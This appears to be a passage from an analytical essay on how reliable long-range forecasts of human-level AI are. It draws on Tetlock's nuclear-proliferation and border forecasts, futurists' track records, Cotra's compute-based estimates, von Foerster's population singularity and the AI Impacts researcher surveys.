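The evidence is much stronger when AI succeeds at tasks that people with late estimates had expected to stay out of reach for a long time. Such successes changed Aaronson's mind. They are strong evidence only if those people really did expect the tasks to take that long, and if the tasks require abilities that human-level AI also needs. A machine that passes exams by memorising the answers provides little evidence about the date.

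Evidence can also favour a later date. A hundredfold increase in computing power contains about 463 of Davidson's 1% trials, so if developers achieved that within a few years without getting closer to human-level AI, that would count as hundreds of failures in his third model. Those years would be much more informative than the same number of years in which nobody tried anything new. It would be a mistake, however, to use the growth of computing power to count the trials and then treat it as additional evidence for an early date. Davidson gives a similar warning about calendar years, because someone may have chosen the first-year chance with fast growth already in mind.

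Davidson's figures leave out how close existing systems are to AGI and how quickly they are improving. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were still far less capable than AGI. This downward correction becomes smaller as systems improve, and at some point it should become an upward one. Caves noted more generally that watching something develop usually gives better predictions than carefully refining the prior.

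In 2009 Aaronson also considered whether to revise his estimate because Yudkowsky and others whose judgement he respected expected AI within decades, but he did not find a compelling enough reason to do so. An opinion is evidence if the people who hold it know something that the prior leaves out. How much weight it deserves depends partly on whether the dates such people predicted in the past have proved right.

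## How forecast accuracy changes with distance in time

Hardly anyone has measured how accurately people forecast events decades ahead, so outsiders have little track record to consult when deciding whether to trust an expert's date for human-level AI. In *Superforecasting* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious events and a few lucky hits. Tetlock had by then collected forecasts that reached 25 years ahead, but the last did not come due until 2022.

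### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

Tetlock and colleagues scored these forecasts in the study that contains the nuclear war estimates discussed earlier. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list, and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Four of the first group and eleven of the second counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation, and nine of the second group as specialists in borders. The others were well-educated generalists.

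Over 25 years, the change being forecast happened in 5 of the 42 nuclear cases (12%) and 9 of the 40 border cases (23%). The table compares the forecasters' average Brier scores, where lower is better, with the scores of two mechanical rules. One rule gives every event a probability of zero, and the other uses the true base rate for that subject and horizon, which nobody could have known in advance.

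| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Always zero | True base rate | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
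| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Averaged over the three horizons, specialists scored 0.034 on proliferation and non-specialists scored 0.057. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that chance could easily produce. Forecasters showed skill at 25 years on both subjects, but expertise improved the forecasts only on proliferation.

The proliferation specialists did better mainly because they were better at distinguishing the countries that would declare themselves nuclear powers within 25 years from those that would not. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did and 9% to those that did not, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. The researchers had expected the opposite, because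 they thought specialists would exaggerate the danger that makes their field important.

Forecast error grew with distance in time, by about 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 a year for borders. Some of this growth comes from harder questions rather than worse judgement, because more borders change in 25 years than in five, and it is harder to score well when the answer is less often no. The true base rate is a fairer standard because its error grows for the same reason. The border forecasters had about a third less error than the base rate at five years, but only about an eighth less at 25 years. The proliferation specialists still had half the base rate's error at 25 years.

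These results depend on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers, and they count as five events because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists. India and Pakistan also tested their weapons within weeks of each other in 1998, so even these three cases are not independent. To check whether the specialists had merely been lucky, the researchers recalculated the results under alternative histories. The specialists' advantage would have grown slightly if Iran had built a bomb, and shrunk but not disappeared if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then done the same.

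Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the study. It was a sideline in a larger project, with small samples and a crude measure of expertise, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The researchers also say they asked "easy questions in a placid period of history". The answer scale was coarse, and 65% of all judgements were zero. This hardly affects a Brier score, but it makes many forecasts look the same when the forecasters may have meant anything from one in twenty-five to one in a million.

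### Why they chose slow changes

The researchers chose these subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. They wanted questions between the impossible, such as naming the American president 25 years in advance, and the obvious, such as whether Iceland is unlikely to build a nuclear bomb. They therefore looked for changes with known causes that happen in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. They compare the task to that of an engineer who can't say when a particular house on a hillside will slide, but can say which houses are in most danger and how the risk rises over time.

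In 1997, one forecaster said that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon nine years later. The forecaster could be this exact because the weapons programmes already existed and physicists had known for decades what a bomb requires. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists did worse at forecasting border changes because political science has no comparable list of what it takes to break up a state.

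In 2009 nobody had such a list for human-level AI either, so forecasting its date seems more like forecasting border changes than the spread of nuclear weapons. It is also harder than both in one respect, because a technological break that has never happened has no base rate. Forecasters could start from a base rate for the other two, since countries had acquired nuclear weapons and borders had moved before 1988.

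Anyone who predicts no change also scores well on subjects that change slowly. Always answering zero scored 0.08 on average for nuclear weapons, not far behind the generalists' 0.057. For a technological break, the same rule would get a perfect score in every period until the break came, and then the worst possible score. A long run of good scores is therefore not enough to tell whether a forecaster has grounds for expecting no change or always expects none.

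Of the events in the study, the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, which has not happened since 1945, is the closest to a break. The specialists had the better record on proliferation and gave lower probabilities of nuclear war over 10 and 25 years than the other forecasters did. Over 50 years, the specialists gave 29% and the others 30%. The researchers had hoped to use the better forecasters' record to narrow the range for 2047 and 2097, but they could not because the groups agreed.

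### Older forecasts and online platforms

A larger collection of old forecasts would help. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for one because Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He found several studies of past forecasting exercises but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them.

Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and Muehlhauser asked whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Others are precise but hard to check. In 1980 somebody predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The definition of a city is not entirely clear, and the available sources gave figures for other years but not for 2000.

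We may learn little even from a forecast that can be marked right or wrong, because few forecasters said how confident they were. Someone who gets half their predictions right was overconfident if they gave each one a 90% chance, but not if they gave each one 50%. Most exercises also lacked a simple rule for comparison, like the two in the table above, so nobody can tell whether the questions were hard. The forecasters had little reason to try, since the organisers of even the most prominent exercises apparently never checked the answers. Where one method did better than another, it is hard to say why without a randomised comparison. Muehlhauser added that the questions a grant-maker asks may differ from the ones in the old studies. He commissioned a new study from the researchers whose earlier methods he found most transparent, but its results were also difficult to learn from.

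This is only a lack of evidence, but people on both sides tend to treat it as support for their view. Believers in long-range forecasting list old predictions that look prescient, while skeptics list embarrassing ones. Muehlhauser also checked the familiar claim, from Tetlock's earlier work, that experts' accuracy falls towards chance after five years. He found that accuracy did fall, but by less than the claim had led him to assume.

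Online forecasting sites avoid some of these problems, since their users state probabilities and somebody records the outcomes. By about 2021, PredictionBook, a hobbyist site that opened in 2008, had collected 47,548 scorable predictions on about 14,000 questions. Predictions on the site appear to be more accurate the further ahead they look.

| Time until the answer | Predictions | Brier score | Brier score if perfectly calibrated |
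|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Earlier forecasts of a question do worse than later forecasts of the same question, so the lower scores on longer questions don't show that the distant future is easier to predict. The most likely explanation is that people ask different questions about the distant future, and more of those have a fairly safe answer. The last column gives the score users would have expected if events had happened exactly as often as they said. It also falls, which means that users gave probabilities closer to 0% or 100% on the longer questions. The gap between the actual and expected scores hardly changes, from 0.024 to 0.022.

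PredictionBook's users also expected too much to happen, and the bias grew with the horizon. Metaculus, a more formal site, showed the same tendency across 798 settled yes-or-no questions. Tetlock's forecasters, however, erred in both directions. Over 25 years they overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by 6 percentage points and underestimated changes in borders by 3. A correction that works for one subject can make forecasts of another worse, so the bias on these sites is not enough reason to push every forecast of AI later. None of the sites' settled forecasts reaches much beyond a decade.

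### The dispute over futurists

Some predictions about technology thirty to fifty years ahead are now old enough to check. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. They became famous for their stories, whereas Arb took predictions only from their essays, non-fiction books and interviews, so he had not selected them for the accuracy of their predictions.

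The table gives the results for predictions of 30 years or more. Karnofsky excluded ambiguous predictions and near misses when he calculated the share that were correct. The last column shows the share if all of those are counted as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving these out | Share right, counting these as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
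| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein poor. Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their telephone screens. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Of the predictions Arb rated difficult, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein 1 of 17. Leech (2022) concluded in Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

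Dan Luu, a programmer and essayist, judged futurists much more harshly the same year. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions strictly as written. Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and Patrick Dixon, the highest scorer, 10%. Luu couldn't score the rest because they had made too few gradable predictions or had written too vaguely.

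The records differ partly because the samples do. Luu graded predictions by people who sold visions of the future for a living, and he thinks most of them had one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, which they applied to subjects they barely understood. Clarke, by contrast, often wrote about the details of rocketry, and many of his correct predictions were that progress would be unexciting. The difficulty of the predictions matters as much as who makes them. The economist Bryan Caplan reports having won all 23 of his settled bets, but he mostly bets against people who have made rash claims, so his 100% record doesn't measure the same thing as a 7% record on bold claims.

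Grading accounts for much of the rest. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu graded the Wikipedia list that one of them had cited for that figure and found 4 of 59 predictions correct. Stricter grading would also lower the Big Three's scores. Counting every near miss as wrong reduces their combined score from 44% to 37%, still far above 10%. But Luu would have declined to grade some of the predictions that Arb called unambiguously right, such as the unfalsifiable prediction that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full.

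Volunteers graded Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false, and Luu and Karnofsky disagree even about how to add up the marks. Luu accuses Karnofsky of reading the results as 12% true, a figure that comes from pooling all the volunteers' marks. If the marks for each prediction are averaged first, only 3 of 105 predictions round to "true". By Karnofsky's own count, false and weakly false marks outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, also made in 1999, had come out about even. This is some evidence that a technology forecaster does worse at twenty years than at ten, although the questions and the volunteers were different.

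A later attempt to grade predictions by machine still relied on human judgement. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used a language model to extract predictions from one of Asimov's newspaper articles and mark them on Arb's scale. The model gave the same mark as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both had found. Its marks were generally harsher, even after Spicer had adjusted its instructions to bring them closer to Arb's.

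On the whole, Luu is more convincing about professional futurists, but Karnofsky's evidence shows that a poor record is not inevitable. Luu himself found people who had predicted the future of computing quite accurately, including Microsoft's executives in the 1990s, and he attributes their success to deep knowledge of the subject. He admits that he picked these examples from memory, already knowing that they had done well.

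Neither side measured how well anyone predicts a date. Most of the Big Three's predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. A prediction could therefore count as correct when the technology had arrived, even though the writer had never said when it would. Scientific American concluded from Asimov's 1964 predictions that almost every new technology takes longer than science-fiction writers imagine. It also noted that several of his hopes failed for lack of will rather than technology. The professional forecasters Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener got about 45% of their predictions for the year 2000 right. Muehlhauser took them to have been at least 90% confident. If so, they knew a fair amount about the future but were far too confident in their predictions.

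### Forecasts that work for thousands of years

How far ahead a forecast stays accurate depends partly on how fast errors grow in the system being forecast. Astronomers can calculate where the planets will be thousands of years from now, while meteorologists can't predict the details of the weather more than a few weeks ahead. Both systems are chaotic, meaning that small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially, but the errors grow much faster in weather forecasts. In the inner solar system, an error takes roughly five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so it grows by only about 0.2% over 10,000 years. If an error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, it grows more than thirty-thousandfold in a month.

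Radioactive decay is predictable for different reasons. A sample of carbon-14, for example, contains so many atoms that chance variations cancel out, and its decay rate stays the same whatever governments or inventors do. The arrival of human-level AI is harder to predict because it happens only once and its date depends on what people decide.

The United States buries waste from its nuclear weapons programme in a bed of salt about 650 metres underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. Federal rules require an assessment of the site's safety for 10,000 years, which involves forecasting both radioactive decay and human behaviour. The decay is straightforward to predict. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so 75% of it will remain at the end of that period. It is harder to predict whether somebody will drill into the waste by accident after everyone has forgotten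 it is there.

In 1990 Sandia National Laboratories, which assessed the site for the government, brought in four teams of outside experts to estimate the chance of an accident. They came from fields such as physics, law and sociology, and included the physicist and science fiction writer Gregory Benford. They first had to imagine who would be living in New Mexico, what those people would want from the ground, and whether they could read a warning. In one scenario, machines tunnel sideways through the rock and so never pass the markers on the surface. The experts could assign a probability to each imagined society, but they had no record of similar cases to base it on, and nobody will be able to check how accurate their probabilities were.

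The Environmental Protection Agency later removed most of this speculation from the official assessment. Under its rules for the site, assessors allow for changes in climate and geology but assume that society stays as it is. They base the future rate of deep drilling on the region's drilling record for the previous hundred years. This is a sensible way to test a repository because it gives engineers a definite standard and stops anyone from assuming that the danger will disappear. But the agency didn't claim that people in the year 9000 will probably drill for oil as Texans do now. Treating the rule as a forecast would repeat Aaronson's mistake of using ignorance about change as a reason to expect none.

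Even orbits become harder to predict once people can alter them. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and shortened the moon's orbital period by about half an hour. A forecaster a century earlier could not have predicted that change from physics alone. They would also have needed to know that people would learn to send spacecraft to asteroids and would choose this one.

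### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that no method could overcome this difficulty. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. If someone could state today exactly what a scientist will discover next year, they would already have made the discovery. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history so far as it depends on new knowledge.

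Popper's argument works well against predictions of what a discovery will contain. A full description of the first human-level AI, written in 2009, would have been a design for it. Predicting a date is different, because one can predict that somebody will solve a problem without knowing the solution. Gordon Moore used a trend to predict in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling for ten years, and it roughly did, although he could not have described every technique that engineers would use. Popper's argument doesn't rule out using trends and base rates, but it does rule out the most direct way of estimating a date, which is to list the remaining steps and add up how long each will take. A forecaster who doesn't know the steps also can't be sure that the trend will last until the final one.

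Popper limited the argument. He accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, so he would not object to a calculation of how much computing power a laboratory could afford in 2040 if prices keep falling at the present rate. The argument is also about predicting what people will learn, and a forecaster who gives human-level AI a 30% chance by some date doesn't claim to know what they will learn.

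Anyone who says that human-level AI will not arrive for a thousand years is claiming that nothing people discover in that time will be enough to build it. One can sometimes know such a thing. Heinlein predicted that there would be no time travel, and he could reasonably think that the laws of physics forbid it whatever people learn. But Aaronson knew of no law that forbids human-level AI, so his "few thousand years" required more knowledge of future science than a forecast for the next decade, because far more discoveries can happen in the longer period.

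Expecting no change is therefore a good rule for forecasting the next year, but not the next millennium. Few discoveries are made in a single year, and most of those are already under way in laboratories, where a well-informed person might hear of them. Popper's argument doesn't support early dates either, because if nobody can foresee the discoveries, their timing can't be predicted.

### Beyond 25 years

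Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to their Brier scores and extended it to 50 and 100 years. On borders, both specialists and non-specialists are projected to fall to the level of someone who always answers 50% (a score of 0.25) just after 50 years. Proliferation specialists are projected to remain well ahead of that level after a century. The researchers consider this a weak argument that needs a theory to support it, and they name several things that would make the projection fail, including a sudden rise in how often the events happen.

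A curve of the same kind shows how quickly such an extension becomes meaningless. A curve through the proliferation specialists' scores of 0.02 at five years and 0.05 at 25 years reaches 0.25, which forecasters can get at any distance by always saying 50%, after about 575 years. Because the published scores are rounded to two decimal places, the answer could be anywhere between about 200 and 4,400 years. Farther out, the curve approaches a score of 1, which would mean that the specialists were certain of the wrong answer every time rather than falling back on 50%.

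Over thousands of years, nearly everything the researchers chose for its stability would change many times, including the list of countries. If each candidate country has a 12% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in every 25-year period, its chance of going without them for 3,000 years is less than one in a million. Whatever allowed the specialists to do well over 25 years, such as knowing which governments had a weapons programme, would have stopped mattering long before then.

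People also can't gradually build up a record at longer distances. *On Futurism*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a hypothetical in which we listen to eighty-year-olds who have done well over three rounds of twenty-year forecasts. A working life has room for only about three such rounds. A forecaster can answer hundreds of questions in each round, but one war or depression may make most of those answers wrong, so they aren't hundreds of independent tests.

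For subjects that change slowly and have well-understood causes, it seems reasonable to expect some forecasting skill at perhaps fifty years. For new technology, the evidence is too poor to support even that expectation, and at a thousand years there is no evidence. This lack of evidence also affects forecasts measured in decades. In the earlier example, forecaster B, whose median is fifty years, puts about 27% of the probability within the first 25 years, while forecaster A, whose median is 3,000 years, puts 2% there. Most of B's probability and nearly all of A's therefore fall more than 25 years ahead, where nobody has shown that they can forecast anything of the kind.

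## The record of dated forecasts of AI and the singularity

People have made dated forecasts of thinking machines since at least 1950, when Alan Turing estimated how well computers would do at his imitation game by 2000. Most of these forecasts were for a few decades ahead, so the dates of some have passed. A good record would be a reason to trust forecasts of a few decades more than Aaronson's estimate of a few thousand years.

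### Predictions from 1950 to 2012

In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published a survey that asked specialists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Their most common answer was "more than 50 years". MIRI considers his sample more representative than those of later surveys. Fifty years passed without human-level AI, so the specialists who gave that answer were right. But it can't help us choose between decades and millennia, because people who expected AI in 2030 or in the year 5000 would have given the same answer.

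A survey at a 2006 conference had the same defect. Of the participants, 41% said computers would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Many were students, and some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness.

Other surveys asked for a year. In a poll at conferences on converging technologies, reported in 2005, the median date for having the computing power and knowledge to build a machine equivalent to the brain was 2085. By 2013 the interviewer Alexander Kruel had collected 19 full answers about when AI would be as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, with a median of 2035. The medians are fifty years apart, although the surveys took place within a decade of each other and used different definitions. MIRI warns that both groups contained too many enthusiasts.

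*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines 95 published predictions of when AI with roughly human abilities would arrive. Researchers at the Singularity Institute found them by searching the literature back to 1950. Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the 50% year if the predictor gave probabilities, and the median expert's year if the source reported a group. When someone had dated only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged, because there were few predictions of either kind, in about equal numbers.

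Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. Predictions were often fifty years apart, and only seven of the 95 went beyond 2100. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive around the time of their own deaths, when it might save them. The predictions did not fit this pattern, since only 12 of the 55 they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

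Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to be bad at predicting when AI would arrive. Psychologists who study expertise find that people develop good judgement when they repeat a task, can break it into parts and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts the arrival of AI does it once or twice and may never learn whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala added that forecasters who assume AI only takes hard work have to show that no new ideas are needed, and they found that many didn't try to.

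Mathematics shows how hard it can be to predict new ideas. In the 1920s David Hilbert is supposed to have told an audience that all of them would probably see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that none would see a proof that a certain number was transcendental. The transcendence proof came within a few years and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, while the Riemann hypothesis is still open. In 2012, nobody understood what human-level AI required as precisely as Hilbert understood what each proof had to establish.

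The database is weaker evidence than it looks. Fifteen of its predictions had failed by 2012, and Armstrong and Sotala treated it as significant that these had the same pattern of dates as the rest. But only predictions with dates before 2012 could have failed by then, so the failures were bound to have short horizons. MIRI also points out that people who think AI is close are more likely to publish a date. The database is good evidence that experts contradicted one another and that their dates resembled non-experts' dates, but it can't show when the typical researcher privately expected AI to arrive.

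### Moravec, Kurzweil and the computing power of the brain

Some forecasters estimated how much computing the human brain does and calculated when a computer that powerful would be affordable, rather than relying on an expert's intuition. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec put the brain's computing power at ten trillion operations a second. He wrote that if the trend in hardware continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

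In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) presents Moravec's forecast as a failure, since the hardware arrived roughly on time and human-level AI did not. Several readers disputed his account of Moravec's book. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought Moravec had expected the great effects of AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Another reader cited a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. On their reading, it is too early to count this forecast among the field's best-known failures.

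In 1993 Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and 2023 passed without it. He had relied on trends in hardware, and when he reprinted the essay in 2003 he conceded that sufficient hardware might arrive before the software did. Ray Kurzweil's main dates, 2029 for a computer that passes the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity, are still ahead.

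Extrapolating a trend worked very well for chess. Kurzweil extended the steady rise in the programs' playing strength and was almost exactly right about when a program would beat the human world champion, which happened in 1997. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, the chess master David Levy asked 43 participants to predict the year. One said 1997, 13 said 1992 to 1995, 28 said 1998 or later (11 of these said 2010 or later), and one said never. Two-thirds of them were therefore too pessimistic about their own field. But chess has a rating scale on which the world champion's strength is a known point, and nobody has a comparable scale for general intelligence. A forecaster who extends a trend in hardware or test scores therefore does not know where on it human-level AI lies.

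The most elaborate attempt to find that point is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. She estimated the computation required for training rather than the brain's speed, because training a neural network takes far more computation than running it. Her lowest estimate, 10^24 operations, is what a brain performs while a child grows up. Her highest, 10^41, is a rough total for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. The estimates in between are based on how much training existing networks need.

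A simplified version of her calculation shows how such a wide range turns into dates only decades apart. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so $100 billion would have bought 10^28. Suppose that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years and that better algorithms halve the amount required equally fast. The cost of training then halves every 1.25 years, and a system that needs F operations comes within a budget of $100 billion after

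1.25 × log₂(F / 10^28) years.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed | Year in which $100 billion is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A human childhood | 10^24 | before 2020 |
| A brain-sized network that learns from short tasks | 10^30 | 2028 |
| The same, with medium-length tasks | 10^33 | 2041 |
| The same, with long tasks | 10^36 | 2053 |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 2074 |

Each extra factor of ten delays the date by only about four years. Cotra's own model, which allowed spending to grow and weighted each estimate, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution) by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. A calculation of this kind can't easily produce a date thousands of years away, because exponential growth overtakes nearly any fixed target within a century. Its weak point is the assumption that the growth lasts that long. If both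 halving times were five years from the start, the middle row would move from 2041 to 2062.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He argued that a brain and a computer program are designed so differently that the amount of computation one uses is no guide to how much the other needs, just as their electricity consumption would be no guide. He thought progress comes from new methods, which change the amount of computation needed by factors that can't be predicted. He was also suspicious of Cotra's median forecast of 32 years because it was close to the thirty years that every AI forecast gives, according to a joke known as Platt's law.

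In the most substantial reply, Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked with both sides, argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few orders. He added that researchers had found many of their better methods because they had more computing to experiment with. He concluded that a forecaster should use computing, labour and time, and give the most weight to computing because it had changed most. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, objected that running old methods on faster machines doesn't turn them into modern ones, and she doubted that any amount of computing would turn a 1960s chatbot into GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that every method stops improving after a certain amount of computing, and that new ones appear in time to take over. Kosoy asked why the relation between computing and performance should stay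 smooth across methods with nothing in common.

The evidence from chess programs partly supports both sides. Christiano reported that modern software would have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold, which supports Shulman's view. But software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could not reach it on any realistic machine. In some other fields, software had contributed more than hardware for years. One planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took a minute in 2003. One expert estimated that faster processors contributed a factor of 1,000 to this speedup and better algorithms a factor of 43,000.

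Shulman's argument justifies using computing power as an input to a forecast, and the progress of large networks since 2020 has strengthened it. The argument doesn't justify much confidence in 2052 over 2035 or 2080. Yudkowsky was right that the target was largely guesswork, but this doesn't make a late date more likely. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

### Growth curves that end on a date

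In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a forecast in *Science* that named a day. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. With t as the year, their formula was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

In this formula, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Starting in 1960, 67 years before the formula reaches infinity, the first doubling takes about 33 years, the next 17 and the next 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 67 years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the point where it becomes infinite is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, because each doubling takes as long as the last.

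The formula worked for a surprisingly long time.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1993 | 5.5 billion | 5.6 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

Von Foerster's population forecast was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Population began to fall behind the forecast curve around 1993, and the predicted doomsday passed without incident. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who dates the peak in the growth rate to the early 1960s. Growth was therefore already starting to slow when the forecast was new, but this was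 hard to tell from the forecast's accuracy over the next thirty years.

Von Foerster probably didn't believe in the date, which would have been his 115th birthday. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, *Time* magazine took the paper as a warning, and von Foerster proposed holding population steady with measures such as high taxes on families with more than two children. The economist Javier Birchenall considers the mathematics sound but argues that the mistake was to treat a temporary phase in human history as a permanent law.

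The forecast's failure is good evidence that a curve can fit two thousand years of data, predict well for another three decades and still be useless for predicting its end point. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because the curve depended on a feedback loop in which more people produced more food and technology, which supported still more people. That loop broke when birth rates fell, and today the global birth rate is slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Falling birth rates don't prevent machines from improving machines. The failure also doesn't support a much later date, because a broken feedback loop gives no reason to expect the explosion in the year 5000 instead.

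In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of Open Philanthropy applied the idea to economic output. He fitted a model to estimates of world production over the last twelve thousand years and let growth vary at random, which gave a distribution of dates with a median of 2047. Roodman did not take infinite output literally, and he noted that growth since about 1970 had been slower than the model predicted. Population was similar in the decades before 1993, when the cause had weakened but the long-run curve still seemed to fit. The loop could also close again if machines take over research, since an economy can produce machines much faster than educated adults. Whether that happens depends on progress in AI, which can't be predicted from past production figures.

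In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus instead asked what would already be visible in the statistics if computing were about to cause explosive growth. That depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, above all human labour. If they replace it easily, a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital and productivity growth should accelerate. If they don't, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest of the economy. Most of his tests came out negative, and the trends that did point towards a singularity were too slow to reach one for many decades. Such tests are better than fitting a curve because they check whether the feedback loop is working. However, they can't rule out an abrupt change in what computers can do, and his data predate large language models.

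### Four surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers for the year by which they see a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The table gives the medians reported by the Hungarian news site Portfolio in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

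| Year of the answers | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date moved 19 years earlier while eight years passed, so the horizon shrank by 27 years. This doesn't fit Platt's law. If researchers always thought AI was the same number of years away, the 2024 forecast would have been 2069.

Under Gott's rule and Davidson's model, the median moves later with each year that passes without AI, but these researchers moved theirs earlier three times in a row. They must have learned something they had not expected, presumably from the same language models that changed Aaronson's mind.

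Part of the change may come from who answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the third survey, had 2,778 respondents who had published at six leading venues. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two. The largest jump in the series therefore coincides with the largest change in the sample. It also coincides with the release of ChatGPT, and the medians can't separate the two causes. (The paper gives the jump as 13 years, which implies a 2022 median of 2060 rather than 2059.)

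AI Impacts sent the fourth survey to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the researchers replied. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 answers. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find researchers. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, so they predate anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

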